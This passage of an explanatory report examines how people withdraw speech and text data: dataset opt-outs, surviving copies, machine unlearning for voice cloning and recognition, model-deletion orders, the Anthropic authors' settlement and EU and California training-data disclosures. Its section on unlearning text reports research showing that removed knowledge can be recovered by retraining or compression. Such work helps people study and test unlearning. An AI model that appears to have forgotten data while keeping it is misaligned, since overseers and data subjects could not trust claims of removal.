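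UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers, lets participants choose between no further contact, no further access to their health records and no further use of their data. If someone chooses the last option, UK Biobank sends research teams the person's code, which is different for each project, and tells them to leave that person out of new analyses. It warns participants that it can't remove them from research that is already finished.

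UK Biobank's method could also work for speech data, because it needs only a code for each participant and an up-to-date list of recipients. A clinical speech corpus with controlled access could easily have both.

### How many copies remain

Even with a complete list of recipients, many copies are likely to survive. If 1,000 people have downloaded a corpus and the custodian can reach 90% of them, 900 people receive the request. If 60% of those delete the speaker's clips, 460 copies remain. The table shows how that number changes under other assumptions.

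| | People reached | Copies deleted | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 900 | 540 | 460 |
| The custodian reaches everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 90% of the people reached comply | 900 | 810 | 190 |
| Downloaders have passed on another 1,000 copies | 900 | 540 | 1,460 |

Raising compliance helps much more here than perfecting the mailing list. To raise it, a custodian could withhold the next release from anyone who hasn't replied, or suspend their account. Neither measure would help with the last row, which could arise if just ten people put the corpus on public websites and 100 others downloaded each copy. The custodian has no addresses for the people who downloaded those copies.

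The custodian can't check the 540 deletions either. A recipient might delete the clips from a working folder and forget about a backup. The custodian should therefore tell the speaker how many recipients confirmed deletion, and not promise that the recordings are gone.

### Keeping recordings on the custodian's servers

A custodian can avoid most of these problems by not allowing downloads. Researchers log in, run their software on the custodian's servers and take away only the results. When a speaker withdraws, the custodian deletes the clips once, and the next experiment runs without them. In the example above, there would be no downloaded copies to find and delete, though the custodian would still have to clear its backups and any working copies researchers had made on its servers.

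UK Biobank has moved this way, and since 2024 has given researchers access mainly through an online platform. The drawback is that someone has to pay for the computing and check what researchers take out. Companies may also refuse to run confidential software on another organisation's machines, and training a large model there may be impractical. If researchers can take trained models away, those models may still depend on the speaker's recordings.

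Hosting therefore suits a small clinical corpus much better than Common Voice, which exists so that anyone can build products with the data.

An easier compromise is to share links instead of recordings. Google's AudioSet, a collection of labelled sounds, lists YouTube addresses and the times of each clip instead of including the audio. If an uploader deletes a video, new users can't get it. But earlier users may have saved a copy, and a person who appears in someone else's video can't delete it.

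### The Stack's opt-out

BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built a practical opt-out for The Stack, a dataset of source code from public GitHub repositories. It works like this:

1. A developer enters a GitHub username into a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?", which lists that user's repositories in the dataset.
2. The developer asks BigCode to remove some or all of them, using the GitHub account as proof of ownership.
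3. BigCode leaves them out of the next version.
4. People who have downloaded the dataset must switch to the newest version that BigCode approves for use.

Mozilla's terms don't require the last step. BigCode promised to email users when the approved version changed, and required anyone who shared the dataset to pass on the same conditions. BigCode still can't see whether people have deleted the old version.

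The search tool is just as useful, because it lets developers check whether BigCode has their work. Common Voice volunteers can't search a release by username, but Mozilla could offer something similar by showing them their own clips when they log in, along with the releases that contain each one.

Few developers used the opt-out. Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode gave people until 20 November 2023 to opt out of the second version of The Stack. Its 2024 paper on the models reports that it removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These held 22,066 files, in a dataset of more than 3 billion. Perhaps most developers didn't mind, since they had already made their code public, but many had probably never heard of The Stack.

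The tool also works by account, so removing a developer's repositories won't remove copies of their files in other users' repositories. To find those copies, BigCode would have to search for matching code.

### Web pages that labs have already copied

Frontier labs offer much less to people whose work they have already collected. A block in robots.txt mostly affects future crawls. Anthropic, for example, treats a block on its crawler as a signal to exclude the site's future material from its training datasets, but this doesn't commit it to deleting pages it has already copied.

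In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. It planned to have the tool ready by 2025 but missed that date. OpenAI also lets people ask it to keep their personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. It could do that by filtering the answers, without removing the pages about the person from the training data.

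A dataset's distributor may not delete the data either. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that the archive's content files did not appear to have changed since 2016. Even if Common Crawl removed the articles, labs that had already downloaded the archives would still have them, just as people who downloaded Common Voice before a clip was withdrawn still have the clip.

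A lab that agrees to delete a page also has to keep it out of future datasets, because the next crawl may collect it again from the same site or a copy elsewhere. The lab needs a permanent block list of web addresses and content fingerprints that its software checks whenever it builds a dataset. Custodians of speech datasets need a similar list because restoring an old backup could bring back withdrawn clips.

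The list of withdrawn material should contain fingerprints, not the text or audio itself, so that it doesn't become another copy. But an exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone changes one word of a page or saves a recording in a different format. Looser matching would catch more of these copies, though it could also remove someone else's work by mistake.

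## Removing a speaker from a trained model

A block list keeps withdrawn recordings out of the next dataset, but it doesn't change a model already trained on them. Training spreads the effect of each clip across millions or billions of parameters, mixed with the effects of everyone else's clips, so a developer can't simply find and delete one person's contribution.

Developers have four ways to respond to a withdrawal.

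| Response | What the developer does | Cost | What the speaker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the data from future models | Deletes the recordings and waits for the next model | Very low | No change to the present model |
| Block an output | Refuses to clone the voice, or disguises it | Low for each person, but the block has to stay in place | Protection for as long as the block works |
| Approximate unlearning | Trains the model further to weaken the data's influence | Hours to weeks of computing | A model that passes certain tests, with no proof that the influence has gone |
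| Retrain without the data | Starts again from the remaining recordings | The full cost of training | A model that never learned from the recordings, but may still be able to clone the voice |

### Waiting or starting again

Developers usually wait and leave the speaker's recordings out of the next model's training data. This works reasonably well if they soon retire the old model. It doesn't work if people have downloaded the old model, because developers can't retire the downloaded copies.

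The next model may also depend on the old one. OpenAI trained a later version of Whisper partly on transcripts produced by an earlier version, so deleting a podcast from the later version's training audio wouldn't have removed what the earlier version learned from that podcast. A developer that promises to leave someone out of future models should say whether the promise covers models that start from an old model's parameters or learn from its output.

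Retraining immediately is the cleanest solution and often the most expensive. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of processor time to train the largest Llama 3.1 language model in 2024. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating that would cost about $62 million. Handling 1,000 withdrawals together would reduce the cost to $62,000 each, still far more than most companies would pay to remove a few minutes of speech. For a small speech recogniser trained on a few dozen hours of audio, retraining is cheap, so there is little reason to do anything else.

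### Sharded training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make retraining cheaper by preparing for it in advance:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, or shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone withdraws an item, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

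They also divided each shard into slices, added the slices one at a time during training, and saved the model before each addition. To remove an item from slice 40, the developer can retrain from the version saved before slice 40 instead of starting over.

How much retraining sharding avoids depends on which shards hold the withdrawn items. With 20 shards, a randomly placed item has a 0.95 chance of missing any particular shard. If people withdraw ten items, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 8. If one speaker withdraws 200 clips scattered at random, the expected number is 19.999, so the developer almost certainly has to retrain every shard. If the developer used the speaker code to put all 200 clips in one shard, it has to retrain only that one.

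Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Withdrawn items | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photos | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Recognising objects in ImageNet photos | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points |

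Accuracy fell on the harder task because each model learned from only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop to about 2 points by starting each model from one already trained on other data. But this method doesn't let people withdraw their data from that starting model.

That is a serious obstacle for large language models, where most of the data goes into the starting model. Splitting that model's training data into 20 shards would mean training 20 weaker models and running all of them for every answer. There would also be no simple way to choose an answer by vote. A majority of 20 image classifiers can decide whether a photo shows a cat, but 20 language models might write 20 different paragraphs, all of them acceptable. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) handled this problem for synthetic data by pooling samples from every model, which works for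 filling a database but not for answering a question. Popular text also appears on many websites, so copies of one article could end up in every shard.

Research on the method has continued, but on much smaller models. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applied it to image classifiers to remove whole categories of images.

A lab with one large model could still use saved versions of it. If a speaker's 200 clips are scattered through a training run, the first will probably appear within about the first 1%, so restarting from a version saved before that point would mean repeating nearly the whole run. If the lab instead trained on all the data that people might withdraw only in the last 5% of the run, it would never have to repeat more than that 5% and any later stages. The order of training data affects how well a model learns,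 so the lab would have to test whether this made the model worse.

### Why retraining doesn't stop cloning

Even perfect retraining may not give speakers what they want from a voice generator. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Voicebox on 50,000 hours of audiobooks, then tried to make it forget ten of the readers. They scored how closely the model's clones resembled each reader's real voice. Recordings of two different people typically score about 0.17 on this scale.

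| Model | Ten withdrawn readers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten readers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

The model retrained without the ten readers still cloned their voices almost as well as before, because a cloning model takes the details of a voice from the user's sample. Asking to be removed from the training data is therefore different from asking that nobody clone your voice. A withdrawal form should let speakers request either or both.

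Kim and colleagues developed teacher-guided unlearning to stop the cloning. They first used the original model to generate speech from a sentence without a voice sample, which produces a random voice. They then trained a copy of the model to produce such a voice whenever the sample came from one of the ten readers, while still training it to clone everyone else's voice as normal.

The method raised the share of words that came out wrong only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4% for the ten readers and to 2.5% for other speakers. Human listeners thought speech for the ten readers sounded somewhat worse, but noticed almost no change for other people. The method also worked on a reader who had never been in the training data. Simpler methods failed badly. One that pushed the model away from its original output for the withdrawn readers got 47% of their words wrong, because the model had learned to produce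 noise instead of a different voice.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports much weaker results from applying Kim and colleagues' published code to another speech generator, F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, the similarity score for clones of withdrawn speakers had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510, while clones of other people had become noticeably less accurate. Lee and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have tuned Kim and colleagues' method as carefully, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will work on a new model.

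### Blocking a voice without retraining

Lee and colleagues intervene while the model is generating speech and leave its parameters unchanged. They average the model's internal activity for 30 other speakers, calculate how the activity for the withdrawn speaker differs from that average, and subtract most of the difference. The method needs no training and only one recording of the withdrawn speaker, and it changes nothing for other speakers.

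The disguise is only partial. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten who weren't. A friend might well still recognise a voice at that level, and Lee and colleagues didn't report testing this with listeners.

A service could instead compare each voice sample with a list of people who have opted out, and refuse or replace any match. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested this with a standard voice-matching model at its default threshold. With only one person on the list, the filter replaced so many other people's samples that their clones were no more accurate than those of the person it was meant to protect. A stricter threshold would wrongly match fewer people but let through more clones of those who had opted out. The filter worked well when the researchers gave it each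 speaker's identity, so the weak part is recognising the voice.

They also trained the generator itself to produce the voice of someone else in the dataset when given a withdrawn person's sample, and penalised it for staying close to the withdrawn voices. The table shows their strongest version. On their scale, which isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues', a different person's voice scores about 0.63.

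| People withdrawn | Similarity for them | Similarity for everyone else | Words wrong for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.87 | About 3% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.9% |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.3% |

When used to remove one person, the method suppressed the voice but damaged the speech. When used to remove 100 people, it left clones of their voices only slightly less accurate than clones of everyone else's. Lertpetchpun and colleagues explain that the voices on a longer list are closer together, so pushing the output away from one withdrawn person can push it towards another. A commercial service might have thousands of people on its list. The method also steers the output towards real speakers who never agreed to serve as substitutes.

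Every form of blocking requires the developer to use a recording or voiceprint of the person who wants to leave, and with a filter, the developer must keep one for as long as the filter runs. In Illinois, this may require a written release. The developer also has to check who is asking, or a narrator could block a competitor by submitting the competitor's voice. Kim and colleagues point out that protecting one person could also stop others with similar voices from using the service.

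None of these methods controls how people use a model once they have downloaded it. They can delete a filter or skip the step that disguises the voice. Changing the model's parameters is harder to reverse, but Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave attempts to recover the suppressed voices to future research.

### Unlearning speakers in speech recognition

A speech recogniser doesn't produce voices, so instead of blocking a clone, its developers have to decide how it should handle the speaker's voice after the withdrawal. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which removed one LibriSpeech reader from the smallest version of Whisper, starts from the idea that people may want a recogniser to be unable to transcribe them. That might suit someone worried about surveillance, but it would be a poor result for someone who withdrew a few recordings and still uses dictation every day.

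*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a more sensible goal, making the model treat the person like any stranger. The team trained a recogniser on 100 speakers from VCTK, a corpus of people reading English sentences, then tried to remove five of them. The clearest traces of training on those five were in one of the model's middle layers. The team's method pushes the five speakers' recordings away from the clusters they form in that layer, while continuing to train the model to transcribe the other 95 speakers.

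They compared the result with a model retrained without the five speakers. They also tested whether the model's internal activity could be used to tell if it had trained on a speaker. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Words wrong, five withdrawn speakers | Words wrong, other 95 speakers | Test score, withdrawn speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.75% | 60.1% |
| Retrained without them | 11.05% | 7.43% | 52.7% |
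| New method | 9.55% | 7.60% | 52.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61% | 6.91% | 64.4% |

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the withdrawn recordings, made the recogniser useless for the five speakers and easier to detect with the test. It would also expose the speakers, because anyone with a recording of one of them could see that the model failed on that voice and guess that the person had asked to be removed.

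The new method matches retraining almost exactly on the test, but not on transcription. On the withdrawn speakers, the retrained model's error rate was 2.15 percentage points higher than the original's, while the new method's model was only 0.65 points higher. Some of what the model had learned from those speakers may therefore remain in a form the test doesn't detect. Ok and colleagues used a simple test, and a better one might detect more. With five speakers, the gap could also be due to chance.

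One method of removing a speaker needs the other speakers' recordings, which a developer may no longer have if a licence has expired. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for software that judges a speaker's mood. Its method uses only the withdrawn recordings, alters some of them to stand in for the missing data, and limits how much it changes the parameters that matter most for everyone else. The software's performance on the withdrawn recordings fell almost to chance, but it also lost some accuracy on other people. Near-chance performance is a strange target for a withdrawal, because a model never trained on the speaker's recordings would normally do better.

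### Unlearning text

Researchers have tested unlearning more thoroughly on language models, with discouraging results. *MUSE* (2024) tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters that had learned the Harry Potter books or a collection of news articles. Most of the methods stopped the models from repeating the text word for word, but all except one left clear signs of what had been removed, and many made the models worse at other tasks. The methods also worked poorly when removal requests kept arriving, as they would at a lab that accepts withdrawals.

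Knowledge that seems to have been removed can also be recovered. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used unlearning methods to remove a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of them. The model regained 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning on the facts left out of the retraining. The facts were independent of each other, so the model couldn't have worked out the missing ones from the ones it was retrained on. The methods had mostly trained it not to give the answers.

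Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Researchers found in 2024 that models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% once the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, as people often do to run a model on a cheaper computer.

Newer methods may resist this better, but it is still a problem. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which tries to remove toxic language, still treats recovery of the removed behaviour as a key challenge. It tests for recovery by training the model further, altering its internal activity and searching for prompts that bring the behaviour back. A lab that offers unlearning to people who withdraw should at least test whether further training brings the behaviour back before telling them that their data has gone.

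### Whether a model holds personal data

Under the GDPR, someone who withdraws consent can usually require a company to erase the personal data it still holds about them, unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it. Training done before the withdrawal remains lawful, so what happens to the model depends largely on whether the model itself contains the person's data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. In its view, a model contains fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, not records about people, so a person can object to what the model produces but can't demand changes to the model. The difference in size between a model and its training data gives this some support. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, and the finished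 model takes up about 16 gigabytes. Even with very good compression, it couldn't hold more than about 1% of that text.

But 1% of 60 terabytes is 600 gigabytes of text, some of it about people. In 2021 researchers extracted more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one person's name, address and phone number. In 2023 another group asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output its training data instead, and the group collected over 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

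Speech recognisers also memorise training data. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models* (2022), Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google covered the names in LibriSpeech recordings with noise. A model trained on the original recordings filled in the right name 11.8% of the time. The model leaked something a speaker had said, not the sound of the voice, so a developer who checks only for voices would miss it.

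The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, since such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting personal data about the people in its training set, either by extracting it from the model or by asking the model questions. The regulator has to consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to show the regulator evidence, such as the results of attacks on the model.

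One of the opinion's examples is a speech generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic that person. It can't be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce their voice. This is also the easiest case to fix, because the company can delete that model and keep the general one it started from. The general model is harder to judge. Its ability to clone someone's voice from a sample proves very little, since Kim and colleagues' retrained model could do the same for people it had never learned from. It would be better evidence if the model produced the person's voice without a sample, or repeated a private remark from one of their recordings.

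The EDPB's approach fits the evidence much better than Hamburg's, because memorisation varies so much from model to model and person to person. A podcast host whose catchphrase appears in 500 episodes is far more likely to have left something extractable than a volunteer who read 20 sentences. The EDPB's approach is also harder to apply, because the developer may have to test for each person.

Courts have considered in copyright cases whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because simple prompts could make them reproduce the lyrics almost unchanged. The same month, London's High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model didn't store them. The evidence of reproduction in the Munich case partly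 reconciles the two rulings.

### Orders to delete a model

If a company unlawfully trained a model on personal data, EU regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the EDPB says they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, so a regulator would consider how serious the breach was, how much data was involved, and whether the company could fix the problem more cheaply, for example by retraining. A regulator is therefore unlikely to order a lab to destroy a frontier model over one person's clips, but might well do so for a small voice generator built entirely from recordings the company had no right to use.

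If a company can show that its finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, even if the training was unlawful. Regulators could still punish the company for the training. The company therefore has a good reason to test for memorisation, but it also benefits if the tests find none.

US regulators have already made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without parental permission, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

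The FTC doesn't always ask companies to delete models derived from misused data. In May 2023, it announced the Alexa case and a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home camera company, on the same day. Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully, but the FTC announced no such requirement for Alexa's speech recognition.

All of these were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose such terms on an unwilling developer. The models were also specialised and fairly cheap to replace. An order against a large general model would affect millions of users who had done nothing wrong, as well as every later model built from it. To identify those later models, the lab would need a record linking each dataset to its training runs.

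Contracts can settle whether recipients may keep trained models before anyone goes to a regulator. The Speech Accessibility Project, for example, lets recipients keep models that contain no more than a minimal portion of its recordings. A custodian with more cautious speakers could require recipients to delete even those models.

### The Anthropic authors' settlement

The largest settlement so far over AI training data required Anthropic to destroy files, but not models. Authors had sued the company for downloading millions of pirated books from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

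Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It had 30 days from the final judgment to do this and certify it in writing to the authors' lawyers. The agreement has no provision for destroying or retraining a model. An author could argue that a model which had memorised a pirated book contains a copy of it, but a court would probably read the clause as covering only files, because it is headed "Dataset Destruction Obligations".

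Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is right, Claude had nothing from those files to remove. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic built only for research. Authors who stayed in the settlement gave up their claims over training on the listed books up to 25 August 2025, including training for research. They kept any claims about what the models produce, and the agreement gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

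Anthropic may keep the scans it made of printed books, even when it also had pirated copies of the same titles. So a novelist could be paid for the pirated copy of a book while Anthropic kept a scan of it and any model trained on that scan. The settlement compensates authors for how Anthropic got their books but doesn't let them withdraw the books.

The destruction may also have to wait, because the clause does not override any legal duty to preserve evidence. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits, in which the files could be evidence. Three appeals followed the final approval, two from law firms that wanted a share of the fees and one from an author who objected to the terms. The appeals delay some payments but not the destruction, because its deadline runs from the judgment itself.

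The settlement drew a far bigger response than BigCode's opt-out. The administrator contacted nearly 595,000 potential claimants directly and gave them a searchable list of books. Writer Beware reports claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works, or 91%. The payment of about $3,000 per book helped, and so did telling people that their work was on the list.

The authors' lawyers have less evidence about the files. The clause entitles them to a written certificate but not to an inspection of Anthropic's servers, and they would need Anthropic's own training records to check the statement about its commercial models.

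## Disclosing and auditing a frontier lab's training data

The authors who settled with Anthropic have a signed statement about which files its commercial models were trained on, but everyone else has to rely on what labs publish. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model. A California law with a similar aim took effect in January 2026.

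### The EU's form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a standard form that developers must fill in, along with guidance. The form is meant to help people enforce their rights, including copyright and data protection, without exposing trade secrets.

| Field | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
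|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, contact details, EU release date and any earlier model it modified | The earlier model's data, if that model has its own summary |
| Size and content | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video; types of content; languages; latest collection date | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets | Names of smaller ones |
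| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video | Who licensed them and on what terms |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; kinds of website; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains and all individual pages |
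| User data | Whether it used chats or data from other products, and which products | How much, and from how many people |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | How much |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books | Details of individual items |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of the filters |

The form counts speech as audio, unless it is the soundtrack of a video. The middle band for audio runs from 10,000 to 1 million hours, so GigaSpeech's 40,000 hours and Whisper's original 680,000 would both fall in it. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these bands. The campaign group had proposed requiring precise figures for the size and composition of each dataset.

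A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. If a lab trained on a million hours of public audio, it would only have to name datasets of more than 30,000 hours. GigaSpeech would appear in the summary, but LibriSpeech, with 1,000 hours, would not.

The list of domains has bigger gaps. It contains names such as youtube.com, so podcasters can't tell from it whether a lab used their episodes. It also covers only pages that the lab crawled or paid someone to crawl. Pages from Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so a lab can take billions of them without listing any of their domains. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that labs answer rights holders who ask about an unlisted domain.

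### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 don't need to provide a summary until August 2027, and may explain that some information is no longer available.

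On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower who prepared the training data could reveal far more than the form requires.

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission says it won't check whether the developer used particular content. A narrator who suspects that a lab trained on one of their audiobooks will need to go to a court or a data protection authority.

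### California's law and the xAI case

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and sets no penalty of its own. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets covering 12 kinds of information, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. The EU form doesn't require developers to name licensors, so California's law could reveal more, depending on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

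xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law was too vague and took its property without compensation (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026)).

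In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He did not decide that the law was constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. The case then went to a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records a brief supporting transparency, filed there on 22 July.

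Labs can meet a requirement to summarize their training data with little effort. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston concluded from the formatting of Anthropic's California disclosure that a chatbot had probably written it. That is weak evidence about the disclosure's accuracy, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

### Three labs' summaries

The table compares Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

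| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Audio "Not applicable", but speech-to-text models supplied some synthetic data | Speech recordings and sound effects | Over 1 million hours of audio, partly as transcripts |
| Licensed data | Yes, text and images | A tick-box answer without comment | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Other private data | Text and images from "diverse domains" | Educational, scientific and mathematical material | Text, images, video and audio from unnamed partners |
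| User data | Chats and coding sessions that users allow or send as feedback; staff use of internal models | Data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings |
| Crawled data | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | Google's crawlers, some of which also serve its search engine | GPTBot, March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
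| Crawled domains named | None | None | None |

Somebody's speech probably reached Claude as text, since speech-to-text models work from recordings. Anthropic doesn't identify those recordings. The audio field on its disclosure form is arguably correct, because the model trained on transcripts and not on sound. But a podcaster who checked only that field for their own words would conclude that Claude had learned nothing from speech.

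OpenAI discloses more about speech, including that its audio contains narrated and conversational material, but it doesn't say how much of the audio it used only as transcripts. Google's single summary covers image generators as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which is built for spoken conversation, so readers can't tell which models trained on the speech. Developers must publish the summary by the release date, but Google dated its first version 2 July 2026, months after Gemini 3 Pro entered the EU market in November 2025.

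Some of OpenAI's answers need explaining. It answered "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, but "Yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, and named ChatGPT. Presumably those chats were with earlier models, because GPT-6 Astra wasn't out yet. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both questions. OpenAI also gives a collection period that starts more than two years before the company was founded, so either someone else collected the oldest pages or the date refers to something other than crawling.

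OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all omit the list of domains that the form requires. OpenAI and Google describe types of website instead. Anthropic adds that it used sites ending in ".com, .org, and .net", which excludes few websites.

xAI released a separate summary for its speech model Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 on the day it put the model on the EU market (xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026)). Other speech models have no summary that outsiders can find, including Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic and Almawave's Velvet 2B Speech, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin.

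### How outsiders score the disclosures

The tracker uses a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method splits the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer has given a contact address. It marks each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gives more weight to the more important ones. The results produce one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

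In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries but was still looking for summaries for 46 models. The lab gave Claude Opus 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The French company Pleias got an A+ for both.

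These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not whether the answers are true. Good grades are also easier to get when the form requires little disclosure. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness on a model trained only on licensed data, for which it had to disclose hardly anything. The detailed scores are more informative. In AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic got 24 out of 100 for the usefulness of its section on crawled data.

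AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also reported in August that developers who named Common Crawl didn't give the version they had used. Common Crawl publishes dated archives, so a version number would let website owners look up their own pages, and adding it would take a lab a few minutes.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led from Stanford University, looks at disclosure more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney both at 14. New questions and newly assessed companies may explain part of the fall. But companies have long scored poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* again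 shows low scores in both areas.

Some of the individual points require little disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* awards Google the point on crawling for naming its crawlers and explaining how to opt out, and the point did not require Google to reveal what they collected. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero on user data. The question was which five products or services supplied the most training data, but the quoted answer instead listed kinds of data that users might provide, including audio and voice.

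### Why labs say so little

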